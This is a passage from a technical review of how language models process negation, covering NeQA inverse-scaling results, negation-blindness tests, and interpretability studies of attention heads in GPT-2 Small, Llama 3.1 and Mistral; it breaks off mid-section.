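By 2022 the largest language models had hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than BERT, and larger models did better on most tasks. But over part of that size range, larger models in several families scored worse than smaller ones on NeQA, a set of two-choice questions that each contain a negation.

### A contest for tasks that get harder with size

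Language models predict text better when developers give them more parameters, training text and computing power, and their results on other tasks usually improve too. Inverse scaling is when results on a task get worse as text prediction improves. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize in 2022 to find such tasks, offering up to $250,000 in prizes (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Each submission included at least 300 test items and results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the items on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won third prizes, including NeQA, and none won a higher prize.

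The prize version had 300 questions, which its creators made by adding "not" after "is" in questions from an existing multiple-choice set. One item asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". People who checked a sample agreed with 98 per cent of the official answers. Small models scored about 50 per cent, which is what guessing would give. Beyond roughly $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, many did worse than guessing, including GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and all the Anthropic models. Some of the Anthropic models had further training from human feedback to behave as helpful assistants, so that kind of training did not prevent the problem. (The organisers did not put the questions to them in the dialogue format they had learned, which may have affected their scores.)

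### How the questions work

In *Beyond Positive Scaling*, Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built a larger version with 1,718 questions, 1,218 of them from negated LAMA, Kassner and Schütze's collection of negated facts. In these, the wrong choice is the original answer, and the right choice is the misleading word that Kassner and Schütze placed before the prompt in their second experiment. A typical item is "Lizards do not have a?", where "tail" is wrong and "song" is right.

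The other 500 come from OpenBookQA, the source of the prize questions. Zhang and colleagues negated these in six ways:

| What they negated | Example |
|---|---|
| an action verb | "cause" becomes "does not cause" |
| a linking verb | "is" becomes "isn't" |
| a modal verb | "can" becomes "cannot" |
| a conjunction | "because" becomes "not because" |
| a word, by adding a prefix | "able" becomes "unable" |
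| the task itself | an added instruction to choose the wrong answer |

Zhang and colleagues plotted their main curves from 100 of the 1,718 questions, drawn at random from 944 whose original, un-negated versions larger models clearly answered better. They selected questions this way to make the trends easier to see. They also left out two of the five sources, on which GPT-3 showed no strong trend in either direction. Other negated questions may therefore give flatter curves.

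Some items have an implausible second choice. "The capital of Azerbaijan is not?" offers "baku" and "kidnapped", and a model might prefer "baku" merely because "kidnapped" makes no sense there. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying how plausible the second choice was. For "Apple is not made by", the alternative could be "Microsoft", "air" or a random word, and the trends hardly changed. The pattern also occurs in questions that people wrote with the negation already in them. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from the exam-style benchmark MMLU, about where heat doesn't flow from according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave high confidence to the answer that would be right without "doesn't", and the lowest confidence to the correct one.

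### The curves

Zhang and colleagues tested four families of models that were available in 2022 and prompted each in four ways. The simplest prompt contained only the question and its two choices. The second added a hint that if the question contains a negation, the model should choose the wrong answer to the original question. The third put a few solved questions first, and the fourth did the same but included the reasoning for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the smallest model to the largest. The row for GPT-3 Text Series, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, starts from the second-smallest model.

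| Family | Question only | With hint | Solved examples | Solved examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters) | 54, 54, 36, 33 | 55, 47, 35, 51 | 51, 55, 51, 22 | 48, 48, 53, 65 |
| GPT-3 Text Series | 53, 48, 31, 56, 71 | 51, 48, 49, 88, 86 | 44, 45, 9, 79, 80 | 45, 47, 89, 98, 98 |
| Cohere (410 million to 52 billion) | 44, 44, 38, 38 | 40, 39, 44, 43 | 51, 52, 8, 8 | 47, 47, 75, 75 |
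| Jurassic (7.5 to 178 billion) | 59, 49, 49 | 58, 48, 44 | 52, 39, 45 | 49, 53, 51 |

Zhang and colleagues classed three of the four model families as inverse scaling when the prompt contained only the question. They classed the fourth, GPT-3 Text Series, as U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then recovered as model size increased. With written-out reasoning, they classed all four as improving with size.

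Some of these labels are uncertain. On 100 two-choice questions, a model that guesses will score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Nearly all of Jurassic's results lie in that range, so its "inverse" and "positive" curves could both be noise. GPT-3's drop from 54 to 33 per cent is too large to be noise, and the prize results, which cover three times as many questions and more model families, also show a decline.

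The recovery in GPT-3 Text Series is real, but it may not be an effect of size. Its last three scores belong to text-davinci-001, 002 and 003, successive versions that OpenAI trained differently and whose sizes it did not disclose. Google's PaLM models are a cleaner test of the effect of size. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the prize tasks on four sizes of PaLM, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Six of the 11 tasks became U-shaped. On the prize version of NeQA, accuracy was 43.7 per cent with 1 billion parameters, 46.3 with 8 billion, 29.0 with 62 billion and 40.0 with 540 billion. Accuracy rose again at the largest size, but that model still did worse than guessing and slightly worse than the smallest.

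One solved example with its reasoning raised the 540-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 89.0 per cent, while the same example without the reasoning raised it to only 61.7. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, solved examples without reasoning lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-001 to 9 per cent and that of the two largest Cohere models to 8, so these models gave the answer to the un-negated question more than nine times out of ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples taught the models the format of the task but not to reverse the answer.

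The written-out reasoning did teach the models to reverse their answers. Each solved example in Zhang and colleagues' prompt answers the question without the negation, then picks the other choice. A model can score 98 per cent by copying these steps. It has to detect the negation, but it need not represent any claim as false. The high scores in the last column are therefore good evidence that the models had the facts, but they show little about how the models process "not" when they answer directly.

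### Knowing the answer and switching it

McKenzie et al. and Wei et al. both explain the curves by a "distractor task", an easier task that a model can do instead of the real one. In NeQA, the easier task is to answer the question as if the negation were absent. The smallest models can't do either task, so they guess. Larger models learn the easier task first, which makes them consistently wrong, and the largest may then learn the real one.

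Zhang and colleagues put this into a formula. Let $a$ be the share of original questions that the model answers correctly, and $u$ the chance that it switches its answer when the question becomes negated. With only two choices, a model can get a negated question right by having the right original answer and switching, or by having the wrong original answer and failing to switch, in which case its two mistakes cancel out. Adding the two cases gives

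$$\text{accuracy} = ua + (1-u)(1-a)$$

Three invented models show how this produces a U shape:

| Model | Original questions right ($a$) | Chance of switching ($u$) | Negated questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| medium | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| large | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The medium model is no worse than the small one at handling negation. It scores lower because it knows more, as a rearrangement of the formula makes plain:

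$$\text{accuracy} - \tfrac12 = 2\left(a - \tfrac12\right)\left(u - \tfrac12\right)$$

If a model switches its answer less than half the time when "not" is added, its score falls further below 50 per cent as it learns more of the original answers. A model that can only guess at the original questions scores 50 per cent however it handles "not". The near-chance scores of the smallest models therefore don't show whether they handle negation better or worse than GPT-3 did.

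The formula assumes that the two skills are independent, so a model is equally likely to switch its original answer whether that answer was right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues offer the formula to explain the shapes of the curves and do not claim that it predicts exact scores.

They also measured the two skills separately. Accuracy on the original questions rose fairly steadily with size, from 44 to 76 per cent across the GPT-3 models. To test the second skill, they showed a model two sentences, such as "Child wants love" and "Child does not want love", and asked whether these were the same or different. Accuracy on this task improved suddenly. With the plainer of two prompts, text-davinci-001 scored 51 per cent, which is about chance, while text-davinci-002 scored 95 and text-davinci-003 scored 99.

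The formula predicts higher scores on the negated questions than either model achieved. Zhang and colleagues convert the second score into $u$ by counting 50 per cent as zero and 100 per cent as one, which gives text-davinci-002 a $u$ of 0.90. Since it answered 94 per cent of the original questions correctly, it should have scored about 85 per cent on the negated ones, but it scored 56 per cent with the question-only prompt. For text-davinci-003, the prediction is 93 per cent and the actual score was 71 per cent. Under the formula, the actual scores imply that text-davinci-002 switched its answer only about 57 per cent of the time and text-davinci-003 about 73 per cent.

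The gap probably arises because the second test is too easy. A model can distinguish "Child wants love" from "Child does not want love" by comparing the words, without detecting that they contradict each other. Text-davinci-002 could evidently detect the difference between the two texts, but often did not use the negation when choosing an answer.

### Why switching might come late

Like Kassner and Schütze, Zhang and colleagues suspected that negated sentences are too rare in training text for models to learn them early. Training reduces a model's average error, so the model learns common kinds of sentence first. To test their explanation, they trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on film-review sentences, each followed by a statement that the sentence does or does not suggest that the film is good or bad. After one pass through the data, larger models did worse on the negated statements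 if 0.01 per cent of the training examples were negated, and better if 1 per cent were. At 0.1 per cent, accuracy fell and then rose as size increased. Training for three passes had a similar effect to including more negated examples.

This result seems to conflict with Kassner and Schütze's artificial-language experiment, in which a BERT model failed to generalise even though half the sentences were negated, but the GPT-2 models had a much simpler task. Every negated example they saw used the same phrase with "not", and they had only two possible endings to choose from. Frequent negated examples can evidently teach a model to reverse one kind of judgment after one fixed phrase, but that requires much less than learning what "not" does in general.

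GPT-3's scores showed no clear decline with model size when the negation was a prefix such as "un-" or a modal verb such as "cannot". Zhang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this was because these forms replace a word in the question, whereas other forms of negation add one.

### What a score below chance implies

Text-davinci-001 scored 9 per cent on two-choice negated questions. A model that lacked the facts would get about half of them right, so text-davinci-001 must have used the answer to the original question and failed to apply "not" to it. The same reasoning rules out ignorance of the facts as the explanation for the other models that scored far below chance.

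NeQA does not show where in the network the failure occurs. Perhaps nothing responded to "not", or perhaps some components lowered the score of "tail" while others kept it ahead of "song". NeQA cannot distinguish these cases because it measures negation accuracy, not sensitivity.

A high score is also ambiguous, because a model can get one by detecting the negation and picking whichever of the two choices it would otherwise have rejected.

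The same two skills complicate the results of a wider survey, *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), which ran GPT-style models on six existing sets of negation tests. One set contained prompts such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", and the measure was the share of the probability of a model's top guesses that went to words known to be wrong, such as "painkiller". Larger models did worse, with 0.083 for a model with 6 billion parameters, 0.172 for GPT-3 and 0.195 for InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Truong and colleagues concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation. But a small model that has never learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller will seldom produce the word, with or without "isn't". The measure does not correct for this, so larger models could do worse merely because they know more.

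This problem affects their classification tests less, and in those tests training mattered more than size. When the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on four of the five sets, by 18 to 37 percentage points. The exception was a set of inferences such as whether a man who does not own a dog must not own a mammal. The answer is no, because he may own a cat. InstructGPT got 47 per cent of these right, and 40 per cent when told that the question required reasoning about negation. Truong and colleagues think it had learned that dogs are animals and applied this to the negated sentence without reversing the direction of the inference. They also found that ChatGPT, then a few months old, did well on a small number of hard items, and cautioned that their main results might not hold for newer models.

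### Identical replies

A test can separate missing knowledge from missed negation by asking each question with and without the negation and counting only the cases in which the model answers the original correctly. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025) did this with trivia questions in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*. Each question came with a web passage containing the answer, so the models did not have to rely on stored facts. For example, after a passage about Jimi Hendrix, one question asks who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967, and its partner asks who did not. Kim and colleagues define negation blindness as answering the first question correctly and giving the same answer to the second. Their score is the percentage of all question pairs on which this happens.

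| Model | Multiple choice: original right | Multiple choice: blindness | Free answer: original right | Free answer: blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 94.7 | 36.0 | 89.3 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 95.2 | 67.7 | 87.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 95.8 | 67.1 | 85.7 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96.9 | 34.0 | 84.8 | 26.1 |

On the multiple-choice questions, Mistral answered 32.9 per cent of the negated versions correctly. On the other 67.1 per cent, it repeated the answer it had correctly given to the original question. Nearly all of the other three models' errors under negation were also repetitions of this kind. This is much more direct evidence than a low NeQA score that the models had the information but did not apply "not" to it.

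Models may get some negated questions wrong because they treat "not" as a mistake, rather than because they cannot process negation. "Who did not set fire to his guitar?" is an odd thing to ask, since the answer is nearly everyone, and a human reader might also take "not" for a slip. Kim and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because models that reason at length before answering mention the negation and change their answers. But that shows only that those models act on "not" once they have written about it. A model that answers at once could still have learned that such questions are usually mistakes.

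By 2025, larger models were doing better on this test. On multiple choice, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had a blindness score 37 points lower than the 8-billion version. Among the smaller Llama 3.2 models, the score on free answers fell only from 46.1 with 1 billion parameters to 41.0 with 11 billion. This drop understates the improvement, because the smallest model answered only 65 per cent of the original questions correctly and so had fewer chances to repeat a right answer. As a share of the questions each model had right, repetition fell from about 71 per cent to 46 per cent.

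Kim and colleagues also found that models repeated the answer more often when it was a famous person or thing, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page. For Llama 3.1, the repetition rate differed by 31 points between the least and most popular quarters of answers. This is evidence against the independence assumption in Zhang and colleagues' formula, because the chance of switching seems to depend on how strongly the model associates the question with its original answer. A possible explanation is that "not" weakens the original answer by a limited amount, which is enough to displace an obscure name but not one as famous as Jimi Hendrix.

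Kim and colleagues looked for evidence inside the models by measuring how much attention Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave to the negated words. Mistral's attention was 0.12 on one free-answer question and 0.02 on one multiple-choice question, which matches the order of its blindness scores. The paper reports only a few such examples, and a high attention weight does not show what a head does with the word it attends to.

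Training for longer reasoning produced the largest improvement in any single model. Kim and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 examples of extended reasoning, and its blindness score on free answers fell from 46.9 to 17.4. When asked which player was not sent off in a football match, the retrained model first wrote that Roy Keane had been sent off, then wrote that the question was about someone who had not, and named another player. Zhang and colleagues' solved examples show the same procedure, but here the model used it without being shown it in the prompt. Asking a model to reason step by step was less reliable. It usually helped, but it raised ChatGPT's blindness score on yes-or-no questions from 30.9 to 35.4.

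### NeQA since 2023

Later results on NeQA come mostly from small models. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, gave the question-only test to two sizes of Llama 3.2. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 38 per cent and the 3-billion model scored 63. These results suggest that models now move from below chance to above it at a far smaller size than in 2022, when the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 33 per cent. But two models are too few to establish how scores change with size, and 63 per cent is still a modest score on questions as easy as whether lizards lack a tail or a song.

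Further training on text chosen for its negations raised the two models' scores to up to 45 and 73 per cent. When Tan and Blanco repeated the training with a smaller set of examples in which each negation cue appeared equally often, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62 or 63 per cent, no better than before any extra training. Newer models still make the underlying error on open-ended questions. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that models changed their original answer after a negation in only 29 to 63 per cent of cases.

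## GPT-2 Small: the search for attention heads that handle negation

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is about the size of BERT-base but predicts the next word instead of filling in blanks. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, few enough for researchers to test one at a time. A 2026 study tested them this way for negation and concluded that a small group of heads in layers 4 to 6 processes it. That conclusion depends on a score whose sign the researchers may have interpreted backwards.

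They built 12,000 pairs of matched affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates. For each pair they measured how probable a target word was after the affirmative prefix and after the negated one. In a pair such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", the prefixes are everything before "France", and "France" is the target. The Negation Effect Score, or NES, is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

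$$\text{NES}(t) = \log P(t \mid \text{affirmative prefix}) - \log P(t \mid \text{negated prefix})$$

A score of zero means the negation cue did not change the probability of the target $t$. A positive score means the target was less probable after the cue. The researchers count every positive score as a failure, in which the model's bias towards facts has overridden "not". The table gives their results, with each mean also converted into a probability ratio.

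| Template | Mean NES | Affirmative to negated probability | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 2.04 | 7.7 to 1 | 100% |
| What something can do | 0.96 | 2.6 to 1 | 60.3% |
| What someone likes | 3.76 | 43 to 1 | 100% |
| Someone's job | 1.30 | 3.7 to 1 | 83.7% |
| Colour | 0.99 | 2.7 to 1 | 86.3% |
| Having an object | 0.08 | 1.1 to 1 | 50.8% |
| Being in a container | 1.88 | 6.6 to 1 | 55.0% |
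| Driving a vehicle | −2.26 | 1 to 9.6 | 24.6% |

### What a positive score means

If the target in the capital template is the true answer, a model that understands "not" should make "France" less probable after "Paris is not the capital of", and its score should be positive. GPT-2 Small did this on every pair, typically by a factor of about 7.7. On this reading, the model responded in the right direction in all the cases counted in the 100 per cent failure rate.

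Kassner and Schütze's results for BERT-large show how odd the scoring rule would be. It would count the rise in the probability of "fly" after "Birds cannot" (an NES of −0.19) as a success, and the small drop in the probability of "dog" after "A beagle is not a type of" as a failure.

The rule makes sense only if the target is a word that "not" should make more probable, such as "Germany" after "Paris is not the capital of". The dataset's design suggests that the target is instead the stored fact. If the two sentences in a pair differ only in the negation, they share a last word, and that word is the stored fact if the affirmative sentence is true. The researchers also describe the capital template as showing a strong affirmative bias, which suggests that its affirmative sentences are true. This is an inference from the design, and it would not hold for any pair whose affirmative sentence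 is false.

Several of the other templates may have no right sign. GPT-2 can't know what an invented person likes, owns or drives, so neither "Anna likes tea" nor its denial contradicts anything the model has stored. Scores on these templates may mostly reflect which phrases are common in English. For example, people have more reason to write that someone doesn't drive a car than that someone does, which could make "car" more probable after the negated prefix. That might be why the driving template, the only one with a negative mean, looks like the model's best.

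Even with the sign reversed, the results don't prove that GPT-2 handles "not" well. "France" could become 7.7 times less probable and still be the model's first choice. Its probability could also fall along with every other country's, if a phrase like "the world" became more probable after "Paris is not the capital of". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the log-probability of a single answer can't separate an effect on that answer from an effect on all answers of the same kind.

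A second candidate solves this problem. If $f$ is the stored fact and $a$ is an alternative, the lead of $f$ over $a$ shrinks under negation by exactly

$$\text{NES}(f) - \text{NES}(a)$$

Zhou and colleagues' negation sensitivity counts a pair as a success when this quantity is positive. If "France" scored 2 and "Germany" scored 3, "not" would have made both less probable but increased the lead of "France" over "Germany". If "Germany" scored 1 instead, the lead would have shrunk. "France" scores 2 in both cases, so its score can't show whether the lead grew or shrank.

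### Patching in the affirmative values

To find where the effect arises, the researchers patched values from the affirmative sentence into the run on the negated one, at the last token of the prefix. Effects were largest around layers 4 and 5 and smaller or mixed in later layers. Among single heads, L5H11 and L4H4 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) stood out because patching either one raised the NES considerably. The researchers concluded that affirmative values push the model towards an affirmative interpretation.

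The formula, however, implies that patching a head that carries the effect of "not" should move the NES toward zero. The patch changes only the run on the negated sentence, so the first term of the NES stays the same. If a head carried the whole effect, patching in its affirmative value would make the model treat the negated prefix like the affirmative one, so the two probabilities would be equal and the NES would be zero. A head that carried part of the effect would move the score part of the way. But the score rose, so the patch made the target even less probable after the negated prefix. Where the score was already positive, as it was for every capital pair, the patch moved the target's probability further from its value in the affirmative run.

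What that implies about L5H11 and L4H4 depends on the target. If the target is the stored fact, the heads normally respond to "not" by keeping "France" more probable than it would be with their affirmative values, which would counteract the rest of the network's response to the cue. If the target is a suitable alternative, the heads keep that alternative more probable instead, which helps the model handle negation.

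A head's values on the affirmative and negated prompts may also differ for reasons other than negation. In a pair like "Anna likes" and "Anna does not like", the last tokens are "likes" and "like", so a patch at that position also changes the form of the verb.

### Ablation and "rescue"

The researchers next switched off increasing numbers of the highest-ranked heads, and the mean NES rose. When they switched off randomly chosen heads instead, the results were flat or noisy. On held-out test sentences from the ability template, removing the selected heads raised the score for all five forms of negation they tried: "can't", "cannot", "does not", "doesn't" and "never".

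These controls are the strongest part of the study. The effect doesn't depend on one spelling of the cue, and ablating arbitrary heads doesn't reproduce it. General damage is also unlikely to explain a rise in a positive score, because a damaged model tends to spread its probability more evenly, which should bring the two prefixes closer together and the score closer to zero.

The researchers interpret the rise as weaker sensitivity to negation. If the targets are stored facts, the rise instead means greater sensitivity, because the gap between "France" after "is" and "France" after "is not" grew without these heads. Even then, the gap could have grown because "France" became more probable after "is", which would be little evidence of how the model treats "not". Settling this would require reporting the two log-probabilities separately.

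The researchers suggest that, on their template sentences, the heads may instead mainly encode "a strong prior for factual, affirmative statements", so that removing them makes the model less inclined towards the fact and helps it respect the negation cue. This is plausible, and it fits the patching result if the targets are stored facts. But removing the heads raises NES, so the explanation works only if a higher NES is an improvement. The scoring rule behind the failure rates in the table treats a higher NES as worse.

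In the last step, which the researchers call rescue, they gave the ablated heads the values saved from the affirmative sentence. This raised the score above its level after ablation, although a rescue would be expected to return it to its original level. The name is misleading because the heads had lost their outputs from the negated sentence, and only those would restore the original behaviour. Putting them all back would restore it exactly, whatever the heads do, so even that would reveal nothing about their role.

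When the "rescue" uses affirmative values, it is another patching experiment that repeats the earlier result for a group of heads. The researchers say it confirms that the heads are sufficient to restore an affirmative bias. Testing whether they are sufficient to produce the response to "not" would require patching values from the negated prompt into the affirmative one. If "France" then became less probable after "Paris is the capital of", the heads would be carrying at least part of the effect of "not".

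### The test on xNot360

The study also tested the heads on xNot360, a set of 360 sentence pairs from outside its own templates. Removing eight heads lowered the mean NES from 0.762 to 0.755, whereas ablation had raised the score in the earlier tests. "Rescue" raised it to 0.764. The researchers propose that in more natural text the same heads may amplify words like "not" instead of favouring facts.

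The change may be noise. The target went from 2.14 times as likely after the affirmative prefix to 2.13 times, and then to 2.15 times. For a mean change of 0.007 over 360 pairs to be twice its standard error, the changes in individual pairs would need a standard deviation below about 0.07, which is much smaller than the differences between templates in the main experiment. Even if the change is real, it is too small to support the claim that the same mechanism operates in both datasets, let alone that it reverses its role.

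Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues (2023) built xNot360 in *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* by writing sentence templates and negating parts of them, so it is not a sample of natural text. The second sentence negates the first in 180 of the 360 pairs. Many of the other 180 still contain a "not", as in "Studying hard will result in good grades" and "Not studying hard will result in good grades". Both sentences could be true, because the "not" applies only to "studying hard". An average NES over all 360 pairs would mix real negations with pairs designed to look like them.

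The dataset was originally meant to test whether models could tell the two kinds apart. GPT-4 got 78 per cent right. GPT-2 labelled every pair a negation and so scored 50 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has no innate understanding of negation. But it may have given the same answer every time because it couldn't follow the question, so the result doesn't show whether its internal vectors represent "not".

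### Middle layers or late ones?

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) followed a direction that separates positive from negative words through all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. On the prompt "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain", the words "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" started out negative and shifted to positive as they passed through the network. Although this is only one prompt, it suggests that the model changes a negated word's vector to reflect the negation, rather than only recording that a negation cue is nearby.

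Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, also studied sentiment but reached a different conclusion about where negation matters. The study used 8,000 sentence pairs of 14 kinds. For pairs that differed by a simple negation, such as "nice" and "not nice", patching had its largest effect in the last layer, layer 11. The effect did not peak in layers 4 to 7 for any of the 14 kinds.

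The two patching studies don't necessarily conflict. Hatua measured the effect with a classifier that reads sentiment from the final layer's vectors, so a patch in layer 11 changes almost exactly the classifier's input. The layers in between can weaken the effect of an earlier patch, so a late peak is partly a product of the method. The NES study patched the outputs of single heads and measured the probability of a word. The choice of measure can change the results even within one experiment. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patching the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, made the last token of the subject stand out much more when the effect was measured by probability than by logit difference.

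Some heads in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Small probably influence how a negation cue changes the next word. It is not yet known whether they help the model apply "not", help it keep to the stored fact despite the "not", or do something less specific. They may not be specialised at all. Researchers who examined all 144 heads with sparse autoencoders in 2024 judged that more than 90 per cent perform at least two different tasks. Influencing the next word also doesn't show that the model understands logic. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, reports that GPT-2 Small performed close to chance on artificial logic tasks.

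The location of these heads may be a more reliable finding than the interpretation of what they do. Zhou and colleagues also found that attention in the middle layers matters for negation in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. They compared two candidate answers, which avoids the ambiguity of the NES.

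## Llama 3.1 and Mistral: suppressing a concept or constructing its opposite

Zhou and colleagues tested how six models with around 7 billion parameters respond to "not", then examined two of them in detail, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. All six were base models, so training as an assistant could not have shaped the results.

The researchers concluded that the models contain components that process "not" correctly, but that attention in later layers often overrides them. They also concluded that the models handle "not Y" mainly by building a representation of the whole phrase, and to a lesser extent by suppressing Y. The evidence for a conflict between layers is fairly strong. The evidence that construction matters more than suppression is weaker, because it depends on how easily a reader can recognise each process in the model's internal vectors.

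### Two ways to avoid "frog"

Under the suppression hypothesis, a model completing the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" raises the scores of words related to "animal", such as "dog", "eagle" and "frog", and then lowers the scores of amphibians, such as "frog". It needs no representation of "not an amphibian", because removing the amphibians leaves only good answers. Under the construction hypothesis, the model combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new internal vector, which together with "animal" raises the scores of words such as "dog" and "mammal".

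The logit difference can't show whether a model suppresses a concept or constructs its opposite. If suppression lowers the logit for "frog" by 5, or construction raises the logit for "dog" by 5, the difference between the two logits changes by the same amount. Researchers therefore have to look at what individual components write into the residual stream.

Both hypotheses are about how a model represents a negated category, not whether it represents a statement as false. The prompts require an example of a category and don't deny a stored fact. A model could therefore represent "not an amphibian" well and still fail to represent "A frog is not an amphibian" as false.

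### Heads that oppose the words they attend to

Suppression seemed more likely in advance, because researchers had already found attention heads that suppress words. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers "Mary" to "John" in 99.3 per cent of such cases, mainly because three heads near the end of the network attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two other heads attend to "Mary" but lower its score. Wang and colleagues called them negative name mover heads and speculated that they keep the model from being too confident when it might be wrong.

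One of these two heads, L10H7, does something similar on ordinary web text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-step process. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict that "love" will come again. L10H7 then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. For 85 per cent of the tokens (words and word pieces) in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. This process accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

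The closest precedent for the suppression hypothesis is a study of how models list answers. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked assistant versions of Llama 3 and Mistral 7B for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. The MLP layers raised the scores of all three answers at every step, including those already given. From about layer 28 of 32, attention heads attended to the earlier answers and lowered their scores, and the MLP layers strengthened this effect. The suppression hypothesis predicts the same pattern for negation, where the model retrieves a whole set of words and then lowers the scores of some.

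But in all of these cases, the heads suppress a word that already appears in the text. In the amphibian prompt, the word to avoid is "frog", which doesn't appear. A head that makes the words it attends to less likely could suppress "amphibian", but something else would have to extend the effect to frogs, toads and newts. L10H7 also responds to a likely repetition with or without a "not" nearby.

Other findings pointed towards construction. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) examined how MLP layers change a model's leading candidate for the next word. In a version of GPT-2, the largest contributions in a layer raised a word's score by 1.3 on average when it took the lead permanently, but changed the score of a word that lost the lead by only 0.1 on average. Words mostly lost the lead because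 others overtook them. If MLP layers generally work this way, a model would be more likely to reach "dog" by raising its score than by lowering the score of "frog". Zhou and colleagues also cite brain research that favours construction in people.

Models may well have attention heads that could help with both suppressing a concept and constructing its opposite. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) worked out what heads do from their weights alone. They looked for heads that implement any of 20 relations, including mapping a word to its antonym, and for heads that suppress the related word instead. In Llama 3.1, a head's antonym score calculated from the weights correlated closely (0.86) with how strongly it promoted antonyms when the model read a sentence. A head that turns "hot" into "cold" would be useful for constructing "not hot".

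### Right half the time, responsive nearly always

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand and used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, with a program to reject duplicates. The subjects include animals, planets, careers, foods and programming languages. They put each question into four templates, which made 648 pairs of prompts:

- "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:"
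- "An animal that is not an amphibian is"
- "Something that is an animal and not an amphibian is"
- "What is an animal that is not an amphibian? It is"

The affirmative version of each prompt replaces "not" with "indeed". Each pair has one right answer for the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one for the negated prompt, such as "dog". The last column of the table gives negation accuracy on a second version of the test, in which the researchers averaged the scores of several right answers and several wrong ones. All figures are percentages.

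| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negation accuracy | Negation sensitivity | Negation accuracy, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 52.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 60.8 |

Adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in almost every pair, but the wrong answer still scored higher about half the time. Averaging over several answers raised negation accuracy by 4 to 8 points, but the gap between accuracy and sensitivity remained, so an unlucky choice of answers explains only a small part of it.

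To check that the high sensitivity was not an accident, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers in each pair with arbitrary words and measured the average shift again. They did this 500 times for each model, and the arbitrary words never shifted as much as the real answers. This rules out that "not" shifts any two words by a similar amount, but "not" might still only make the model less certain. Lower certainty would also shift the real answers more, because the model has no consistent preference between two arbitrary words that could weaken.

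The accuracy figures show that "not" does more than make the models less certain. In Llama 3.1, the "dog" answer scored higher than the "frog" answer on about 5 per cent of affirmative prompts and 50.5 per cent of negated ones. Replacing "indeed" with "not" therefore reversed the order of the two answers in at least 45 per cent of pairs, which a loss of certainty alone could not do. The same calculation gives at least 41 per cent for Mistral and 51 per cent for Qwen2.5, the lowest and highest of the six models. Some of the shift may come from "indeed" strengthening the "frog" answer, since the test has no version that omits both words.

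### Switching off the later attention

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers was keeping "frog" ahead, and tested this with a form of ablation they call attention sinking.

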